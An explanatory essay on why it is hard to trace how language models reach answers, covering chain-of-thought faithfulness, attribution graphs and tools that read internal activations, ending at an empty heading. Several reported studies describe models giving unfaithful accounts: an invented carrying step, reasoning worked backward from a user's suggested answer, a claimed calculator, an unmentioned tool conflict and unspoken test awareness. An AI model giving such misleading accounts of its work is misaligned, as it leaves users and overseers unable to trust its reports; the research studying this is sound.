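# Why it is hard to trace how a generative AI model reached its answer

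## What it means to trace an answer

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one kind, the large language model. Tracing an answer means finding out what information went into it and what steps led from the question to the reply. Nobody can do this in full for today's models, not even the engineers who build them. The models do write explanations of their answers, often very readable ones, but much of the difficulty lies in judging whether those explanations accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

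Suppose a user takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot replies that the two should not be taken together without a doctor's advice. It explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and cause bleeding, and that warfarin makes any bleeding harder to stop. It then links to a health service's page and an article in a medical journal.

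Although the advice is correct, the user might still want to know three things about it. The first is its provenance, meaning whether the information came from the model's training texts, something the user typed, or a web page the chatbot had just fetched. The second is what computation turned the question into this reply rather than the opposite one. The third is whether the reasons are true and would justify the advice no matter who gave it.

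A pharmacist can determine whether the reasons are sound without knowing anything about the chatbot. Provenance and computation concern the model's history and inner workings, which pharmacology can't reveal. These questions are easy to confuse because the links look like a record of provenance and the reasons look like a record of the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where the difference matters. A model reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that explanation and make good use of it. But the copying may hide systematic errors, because a patient who only resembles the old cases could get the same diagnosis with an equally good textbook explanation.

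### How a language model produces text

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer is a large set of arithmetic operations that combines each token's numbers with those of the tokens before it to produce a new list for that token. Each of these new lists is called an activation. The last layer produces a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually one of the highest-scoring, adds it to the text and repeats the computation to choose the next token. A 200-word answer takes a few hundred repetitions.

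The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Developers set them by training the network on a huge quantity of text, adjusting the weights so that it predicts the next token better. They usually train it further on people's ratings of its replies. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (Jarzębowicz, Przybyłek and colleagues, 2026) explains that what the network has learned lies in the strength of these connections. The network contains no file on warfarin that somebody could open, and no record of which text it learned each thing from.

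The model also gets information from the prompt, the text it receives when the user asks a question. The prompt includes the question, the earlier conversation and usually some hidden instructions from the company. Many chatbots also search the web or a store of documents and add what they find to the prompt. The network mixes all of this with the information in its weights. The sentence about the stomach lining could come from the weights, from a leaflet that the user pasted in, or from the health service's page, and it would read the same in each case.

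Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. Users once had to ask for a trace, but what Jarzębowicz and colleagues call reasoning models write one by default. For the warfarin question, the trace might cover what each drug does, how they interact, and whether a small dose changes anything. The model generates the trace one token at a time, like any other text, and then computes the answer with the trace as part of its input, so the trace can shape the answer. But the prompt is still part of the input, and nothing in the basic design makes the answer depend on the trace. For every token, the layers also do a lot of computation that never appears as text.

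### Opacity in practice and in principle

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most widely cited definition of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time, roughly those that bear on whether the result deserves belief. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

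Much depends on which elements count as relevant, and Humphreys lets that vary with the kind of process. Two mathematicians may disagree over whether a step in a proof matters or is too trivial to mention. A patient who only wants to avoid harm may just need to know that the chatbot's advice matches official guidance, while an engineer looking for the cause of a wrong answer needs to know far more. The word "all" also makes the test strict, since one unknown element is enough to fail it. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. That view suits language models better, because researchers know some things about how particular answers arise.

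*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) identifies three causes of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. Companies and states deliberately keep some things secret, most people lack the technical training to read code, and some opacity comes from the nature and scale of machine learning itself. All three apply to the warfarin answer. The company may not publish what it trained the model on, and the user probably could not read the code if it were published. Even an engineer who could see the code, the weights and every activation would face billions of unlabeled numbers. Disclosure and technical training can address the first two causes, but they do little about the third.

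Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell to separate opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it with enough skill or time, but it has too many parts or they lack the expertise. Developers may also replace a model before anyone has finished examining it. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that large language models are opaque in both ways. Their case for opacity in principle is weaker, because among the causes they list are mathematics that nobody knows yet and layers whose meaning people cannot fully identify, and research might remove either. Humphreys's definition of essential opacity is stricter, since it requires that humans, by their nature,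 be unable to know the system's elements.

Humphreys had little patience with talk of what is possible in principle. A person with enough paper could repeat every multiplication behind the warfarin answer, but it would take far longer than a lifetime and produce only a heap of sums. Humphreys borrows the physicist Steven Weinberg's image of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be a mountain of tape, and nobody could find the water's temperature or turbulence by looking at it. Humphreys later wrote of the "representational opacity" of neural networks. As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts, part of the idea is that no one can tell how the network represents the thing it makes predictions about.

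Philosophers disagree over whether opacity comes from people's limitations or from the machine. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues against Humphreys and Burrell that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from people's limitations. Either way, tracing an answer requires both access to all the numbers and a description of the computation that is true and short enough to understand.

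### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is meant to be such a description, but it can read well without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the actual basis for the forecast.

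An unfaithful explanation can even help people. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing will reject more of the wrong answers and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked. So we can't conclude that explanations are faithful just because people make better decisions with them than without them.

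Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They argue that a test should not reward explanations for matching the reasoning a person would have used, because wrong answers need explaining as much as right ones. They want researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where it fails. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

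### Four criteria and a dispute

Barez and colleagues, who argue that nobody should treat a reasoning trace as an explanation without further checks, break the idea down further. For them an explanation is faithful if it is a correct "causal abstraction" of the computation, meaning a simplified account that keeps the causally important parts and gets the relations between them right. One of their examples is the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. A typical trace works out the long side, 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30. They set four criteria:

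- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference to the answer. If someone can change "the long side is 13 cm" to "the long side is not 13 cm" and the model still answers 30, the step was idle.
- Causal dependence: the answer rests on the stated reasoning. Someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt, and the model copies 32 from it without mentioning the line.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause. The user remarks that a friend takes warfarin and ibuprofen without trouble, the remark tips the chatbot's answer to yes, and the trace covers only dosage.
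- Soundness: the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning. A trace that goes from "ibuprofen needs no prescription" to "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" fails.

Experiments have found many traces that omit what decided the answer, and how serious this is depends on how complete a trace has to be. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of the Barez paper, argue that an incomplete trace is not necessarily unfaithful, because putting many parallel computations into a sequence of sentences inevitably leaves something out. Barez and colleagues partly agree, since they ask a trace to include only the critical causes, not every internal operation. The two sides therefore disagree about which omissions are critical. A trace need not list everything the network associates with warfarin, but if a friend's remark reversed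 the advice, it is hard to dismiss its omission as a detail lost in compression.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithfulness without soundness, by the route that information takes. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In a faithful case the information that matters travels from P to C to A, and in an unfaithful one some of it takes a shortcut straight from P to A. This gives three requirements:

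- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer once one knows the trace.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, which means that for someone who already has the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

A trace can be sufficient without being necessary. It may contain everything a reader needs to infer the answer even though the model answered directly from the prompt, in which case the trace is a rationalisation. The scheme is also limited because it follows information only from the prompt onwards. Suppose a chatbot had learned in training only the bare rule "avoid combining warfarin and ibuprofen", and it wrote that rule into its trace and copied it into the answer. The trace could meet all three requirements, but the user still wouldn't know where the rule came from.

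Barez and colleagues are somewhat inconsistent about soundness. They write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few lines later they call the four criteria jointly necessary. The first position is better. If the chatbot's computation really does run from "no prescription" to "safe", a trace that includes that step is faithful even though the pharmacology is wrong, and an engineer would learn more from it than from a tidy paragraph on clotting. Barez and colleagues also describe a trace that gives the triangle's long side as 16 cm and then, without comment, adds 13 cm in the final sum. That trace is unfaithful because it omits the correction, a fault that completeness already covers without a soundness requirement.

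Correctness and faithfulness are evidently different things, though measurements of how they relate are rougher than they look. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful. The experts judged 189 of the 393 traces that led to wrong answers to be faithful, and 185 of the 790 that led to right answers to be unfaithful. The faithful share was higher among right answers (77% against 48%), but some of that gap may come from the labelling. The experts could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they relied on signs in the text. They counted gaps and contradictions as signs of unfaithfulness, which made poorly reasoned traces more likely to be labelled unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against using human judgement in this way. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead computes unfaithfulness partly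 from how much a model's predictions depend on steps whose meaning does not support them. On that measure, more unfaithful answers tended to be more uncertain, but there was no consistent link between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right.

A wrong answer is only a rough sign of bad reasoning, so neither result is conclusive on its own. Both are consistent with the view that judging soundness means asking the pharmacist's question, whether the reasons support the advice. A pharmacist can answer that without running the chatbot.

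## What the model computes before it writes a word

Before a chatbot writes the first word of an answer, the prompt passes through every layer of the network, where much of the computation that determines that word takes place. Engineers can record every activation along the way, but they can't read the recording as a series of steps.

Tracing an answer is hard partly because a single number inside the model can stand for several concepts. Each layer contains many simple units, called neurons, that each output one number. Most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, rather than one responding only to Texas and another only to bleeding. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. For example, a model with two neurons could use (1, 0) for poetry, (0,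 1) for tax law and (1, 1) for volcanoes. A 1 from the first neuron could then mean poetry or volcanoes, and a text about both poetry and tax law would look like one about volcanoes. The scheme therefore works only if texts rarely combine poetry and tax law.

The network also does many things at once. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how a small 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". They found two routes running in parallel. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and makes the names of all sports more likely. The other starts from Jordan's name and makes "basketball" more likely and "football" less likely. When the researchers suppressed either route, the answer changed a lot, but the other route changed much less.

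Some routes are also redundant, meaning each could produce the answer without the others. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model finding the square root of 144 might simultaneously retrieve the fact that 12 × 12 = 144, run through a procedure for square roots, and match the question to similar ones from training. If researchers disable one route, another can take over, which is known as the Hydra effect. So if an engineer removes part of a network and the answer doesn't change, that part may still have been contributing to it.

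Later layers work on what earlier layers produced. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which early layers work out an intermediate fact and later layers use it. The number of layers limits how many steps that depend on one another can fit into one pass, and a model with too few layers for a question fails on it. The model can get around this limit by writing a reasoning trace, because it can then read its earlier results back in as text.

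### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the parts of a computation that contributed to one token of output, with arrows for their effects on each other. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set out the method. In a companion paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They went from prompt to graph in five steps:

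1. They train a readable substitute for the neurons. It consists of "features", units that together reproduce the neurons' output as closely as possible, with a penalty in training that keeps most features switched off at any moment. A feature that is rarely on tends to stand for something a person can name. The largest set for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.
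2. They fit the substitute to the prompt. The features never match the neurons exactly, so the researchers add "error nodes" that supply whatever is missing. They also copy the model's attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and hold its pattern fixed.
3. They calculate the arrows. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions. Feature s contributes a × w to feature t, where a is how strongly s is active on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection between them. If "Texas" had a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 to "say Austin", it would contribute 1.
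4. They prune and label the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software keeps the parts that most affect the output, typically a tenth of the nodes, at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained. The researchers then read texts on which each feature is active, give it a name and group similar features by hand.
5. They test the graph on the original model. So far the graph only describes the substitute, which might reach the same output by other means. The researchers therefore suppress or boost a group of features inside the real model and check whether the rest changes as the arrows predict.

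The graph for the Dallas prompt had a chain from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "say Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked out the state first, although the word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

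The same graph had arrows running directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a memorised association also helped produce the answer. Other models sometimes have only the association. In one experiment that Pan and colleagues review, performance on multi-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed such shortcuts.

### How much the graphs leave out

No single percentage shows how much the graphs miss, because the measures test different things. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their 18-layer model with features in place of its neurons, and no error nodes to correct them, it chose the same next token as the original half the time. They had left out easy tokens, so the match on ordinary text would probably be better. For Haiku, the features reproduced the neurons' output with a normalised error of 21.7%. In one graph that they present as representative, known features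 and prompt tokens supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. The rest started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

The tests on the real model were also only partly successful. One feature's influence on another in the graphs correlated fairly well with the measured effect of removing the first feature (0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank), but predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change.

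The method's most serious gap is probably attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, the step that most needs explaining, because that happened in the attention pattern, which the method takes as given. The graphs also contain only active features, so if a model makes up a fact because something switched off its "can't answer" features, the standard graph won't show that cause.

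Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say their explanations of even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The cases are best read as proof that certain mechanisms exist, since nobody knows how common those mechanisms are.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Haiku added 36 and 59, one route in its graph combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. Another route used only the last digits, and the model had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answered 95. This differs from the method most people learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

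When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, though the same logic predicts 92, so the diagram doesn't capture every detail. Disrupting the last-digit route left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. This result is more telling because it is hard to reconcile with carrying, in which the tens digit can't be worked out until the ones digits have been added.

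When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. They checked that the model had used the same features in this conversation as when it was given only the sum. They think the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the method taught in school.

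Barez and colleagues class this as an omission because the reply leaves out the memorised table, and they describe such accounts as lossy rather than false. That seems too generous, because although the part about 6 and 9 corresponds to the last-digit route, the reply also includes a carrying step that has no counterpart in the graph. Unless that step is hidden in the error nodes, the reply is wrong about where the 9 in 95 came from.

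The last-digit feature was also active when the prompt didn't ask for a sum. When Haiku completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped to produce the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the year to 1998. The date therefore came at least partly from arithmetic, though a reader would naturally assume that the model had memorized it.

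### Working backwards from a planted answer

The model wrote its account of the sum after it had answered, so the account could not have affected the answer. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it might more accurately show how the model reached it. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by giving Haiku a problem that required cos(23423), which Haiku cannot compute directly. In the prompt, the user also said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

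In the trace, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4. The graph showed that the features behind "0.8" worked backward, dividing the 4 from the user's remark by the 5 from the coming multiplication. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the trace consistently ended at the new one.

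The researchers ran two comparisons. When the problem used the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can compute, the model calculated the root correctly whatever answer the user suggested. When the problem used the cosine and the user suggested no answer, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In all three cases, the written working looked ordinary. The experiment is somewhat artificial, though, because the researchers already suspected what they would find. They also could not explain why the model used the user's answer, because that again depends on attention.

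Working back from a goal is not a fault in itself. When Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme, its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a different word at that point made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The cosine trace is misleading because it presents the 0.8 as a result when the model chose it to fit.

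### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and even when the two papers appeared in March 2025 it was Anthropic's lightweight model. A current model may well add numbers by a different method. Anthropic has continued to use attribution graphs. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, lists them among the practical tools staff tried when investigating the model's behaviour before release. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model often registered that it was being tested but did not always write this, and that its reasoning text was denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. These are signs that newer models still leave important computation unwritten, but they do not trace how a model gets from a question to an answer.

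Several papers from 2026 try to make tracing easier. Labelling and grouping features by hand is slow, and a trained person needs an hour or two to get the overall picture of one graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do the labelling and grouping. The annotations were useful, but the test covered only one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignored where in the network and the text each feature sat. *ADAG* (2026) also automates the descriptions, and in its experiments builds the graph from the model's own neurons. This avoids using a substitute that might work differently from the original, but neurons are harder to interpret. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in the model's written reasoning to get a small graph for each sentence, which could extend the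 cosine test to cases where nobody knows in advance what to look for. Other recent tools, such as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders, turn activations into words without drawing a graph.

### Whether sentences can describe parallel causes

Barez and colleagues argue from findings like these that a single sequential narrative "can capture at most one of many simultaneous causal pathways", because the model's computation is distributed and parallel. They acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models, but they expect the mismatch between narrative and computation to persist in larger ones because they share the same basic design.

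The argument is too strong as stated, because sentences that come one after another can still describe things that happen at the same time. For example, "I estimated that the sum was about 92 and separately worked out that it ends in 5" covers both of Haiku's routes. The weaker claim that no readable text could include everything is right, since even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. But by Barez and colleagues' own definition, a faithful account needs only the causes that matter.

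Lindsey and colleagues propose that models learn to explain and to calculate separately. That would help explain why Haiku wrote about carrying instead of the method it used. The parallel design does not explain this. If they are right, training might narrow the gap between a model's explanations and its calculations, although Barez and colleagues cite attempts to train models towards faithful explanations that only partly worked.

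The two cases differ in whether the written explanation includes the causes that matter. If Haiku had written "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", it would have left out the direct association between the two cities but included the step that turned the answer into Sacramento when the researchers changed it. That explanation would be faithful for most purposes. The cosine trace's omission is more serious, because it leaves out the user's suggestion, and changing the suggestion changed the result every time.

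Redundancy makes it harder to tell whether a step contributed to the answer. If the direct association had been strong enough, Haiku might have answered "Austin" even with the Texas features suppressed, and a simple removal test would have made the Texas step look irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary, especially when several cooperate. Replacing the Texas features with California ones is a better test, because it shows what the step contributes even when a backup exists. The absence of a word from the model's written reasoning is also an unreliable sign that the idea played no part. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint in the prompt could influence the answer partly through a reasoning trace that never mentioned the hint.

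Whether an explanation can leave out the direct association also depends on what the reader wants to do with it. The omission doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the capital of Texas, but it may matter a good deal to an engineer trying to correct a fact stored in the model. Pan and colleagues describe research on editing models' knowledge in which the edits often failed because neurons linked the first item in a chain directly to the last. Such a model can keep giving the old answer after the middle step is changed.

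## Turning internal states into words

An attribution graph can show how a model arrived at one token, but it is slow to read. In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that translate an activation directly into words. The Jacobian lens, from July, gives a ranked list of single words. A natural language autoencoder, from May, writes a short description in English. Both describe the computation at one point rather than how the model reached its answer, and the words may be wrong.

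### The Jacobian lens

A language model's last step turns the final layer's activation into a score for every token. The simplest way to read an earlier layer is to apply that step directly to its activation, skipping the layers in between. This older method, called the logit lens, works fairly well near the end of the network. In earlier layers it often produces gibberish, because those layers represent information in a different format.

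Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which first converts the activation into the final layer's format. To build the converter, they calculated how a tiny change to each number in an activation would change each number in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. A table of such sensitivities is a Jacobian. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 ordinary prompts:

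J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. The fraction is the change in the final activation per unit of change in the earlier one. Each layer has its own table.

An activation can affect the next word for reasons specific to one prompt. Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts mostly cancels out those effects, leaving the activation's general tendency to make the model say a particular word, now or later.

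To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by the table and then apply the model's usual last step:

readout = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

"Norm" rescales the numbers, W holds the weights that score each token, and "softmax" turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the readout. If raising one number in the activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 on average, the sensitivity is 3. Ignoring the rescaling, a value of 2 for that number then adds 6 to the score. The lens adds up contributions like this from thousands of numbers.

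One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The readout from the middle layers included "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and then 49 reached the top of the readout at successively later layers. *J-Space* (2026), an independent account of the method, describes a similar result on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed nothing similar until after layer 26.

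The lens has one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary, so a concept that takes several tokens to write is hard to find. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. A word's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the idea.

### Swapping soccer for rugby

A word in the readout could also be a by-product that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues tried changing it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. The readout showed "Soccer" at the colon just before the model's answer, which was also "Soccer".

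They then reran the prompt while altering the model's activations. Every word in the vocabulary has a lens vector, a direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that word. At each token, the researchers removed the part of the activation along the soccer vector and added the same amount along the rugby vector. They changed nothing else, and the model answered "Rugby". Swaps in 14 categories, including languages, countries and animals, reliably moved the new item towards the top of the model's likely answers.

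This is less surprising than it looks because the researchers built the lens from effects on output, so its vectors should change the output. It would be more informative to know whether the model could also report a concept from the parts of its representation that the lens misses.

To find out, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. This gave them a vector for the concept as a whole. They then found the combination of up to 16 lens vectors that best matched it, which they call its J-space component. This component held a median of only 6 to 7% of the concept's variance, which here means its share of the vector's squared length. They repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same strength:

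| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the new item reached the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component (6 to 7% of the variance) | 59% |
| The remainder (about 93%) | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to depend on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their normal values to keep the concept from re-entering the J-space in a later layer, the remainder had no effect.

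The experiment scaled the two parts to equal strength, so the 59% does not measure how much each contributes in ordinary use. Without that scaling, a component with 6 to 7% of the variance is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" there, the model's answer changed from 8 legs to 6. For 90 two-step questions, they also split the vectors for the unspoken middle steps into a J-space component and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer to the one that matched the new middle step in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when they kept it from re-entering the J-space.

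Other swaps were less reliable. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the answer whether the prompt asks for a capital, a language or a continent. Across 16 tasks of this kind, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked poorly for number words, either because the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens may have the wrong vectors for them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

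### What this means for self-report

These results imply that a model can put into words only a small part of what it represents. But the 6 to 7% figure doesn't measure how much of its knowledge the model can report. As *J-Space* points out, variance doesn't translate directly into an amount of information, and much of the rest concerns things like grammar and bookkeeping that few users would ask about.

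More direct evidence comes from tasks in which the model uses a fact without holding it in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of roughly equal length. When they asked it to continue a passage, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. Changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where the lines broke. When they asked how long the lines were, number words appeared in the readout at twenty positions in the text, and the model answered 46. The same change now made it answer 65.

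The model evidently had the line length available in both cases, but only the question brought it into the J-space. So a correct answer about line length doesn't show that the model used that reportable number when it broke the lines. More generally, asking a model how it did something may activate a representation that played no part in doing it.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been in the readout for both tasks, so a word's presence there does not prove that the model is using it for the task at hand.

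Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. Scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when the range was wide. Performance on mathematics problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered at once. The researchers interpret this to mean that a model that writes out its steps doesn't have to hold the same results internally.

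### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't express a thought such as "the user's first language is probably Russian". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that can. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

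- The verbalizer takes one activation, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes four or five snippets of text describing it.
- The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to reproduce the original activation. It is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from.

Anthropic describes this as a round trip from activation to text and back. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstructed one ĥ:

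loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's loss to the loss from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gave a loss of 10 and the reconstructor's loss was 3, the score would be 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer began producing garbled text while its score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read a piece of text. They also penalised the verbalizer for straying too far from the style of these summaries. They acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, since the verbalizer starts by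 imitating one model's guesses about another.

The descriptions have nevertheless helped to trace some puzzling answers. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and never mentioned the conflict, so a user would have assumed the number came from the tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then used its own result. An attribution graph supported this explanation.

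In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned that language well before the model began to write in it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they confirmed this by finding examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

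### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which an earlier Claude model completed with a rhyme it had planned in advance. The NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activation at the end of this line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at that point.

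The edit worked about half the time. Successful completions ended in "mouse" or "house", such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Others were odd, including one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one reconstructed from the edited text did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The plan may also depend on other layers or tokens, or the reconstruction may be too rough.

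The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference to the activation, the model gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward.

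Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, interpret the result more cautiously. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if it had been told that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that the altered state affects the choice, but that state could be a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. This interpretation seems right. The effect is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and that they could not reproduce the setup on the public version of the model.

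### Invented details

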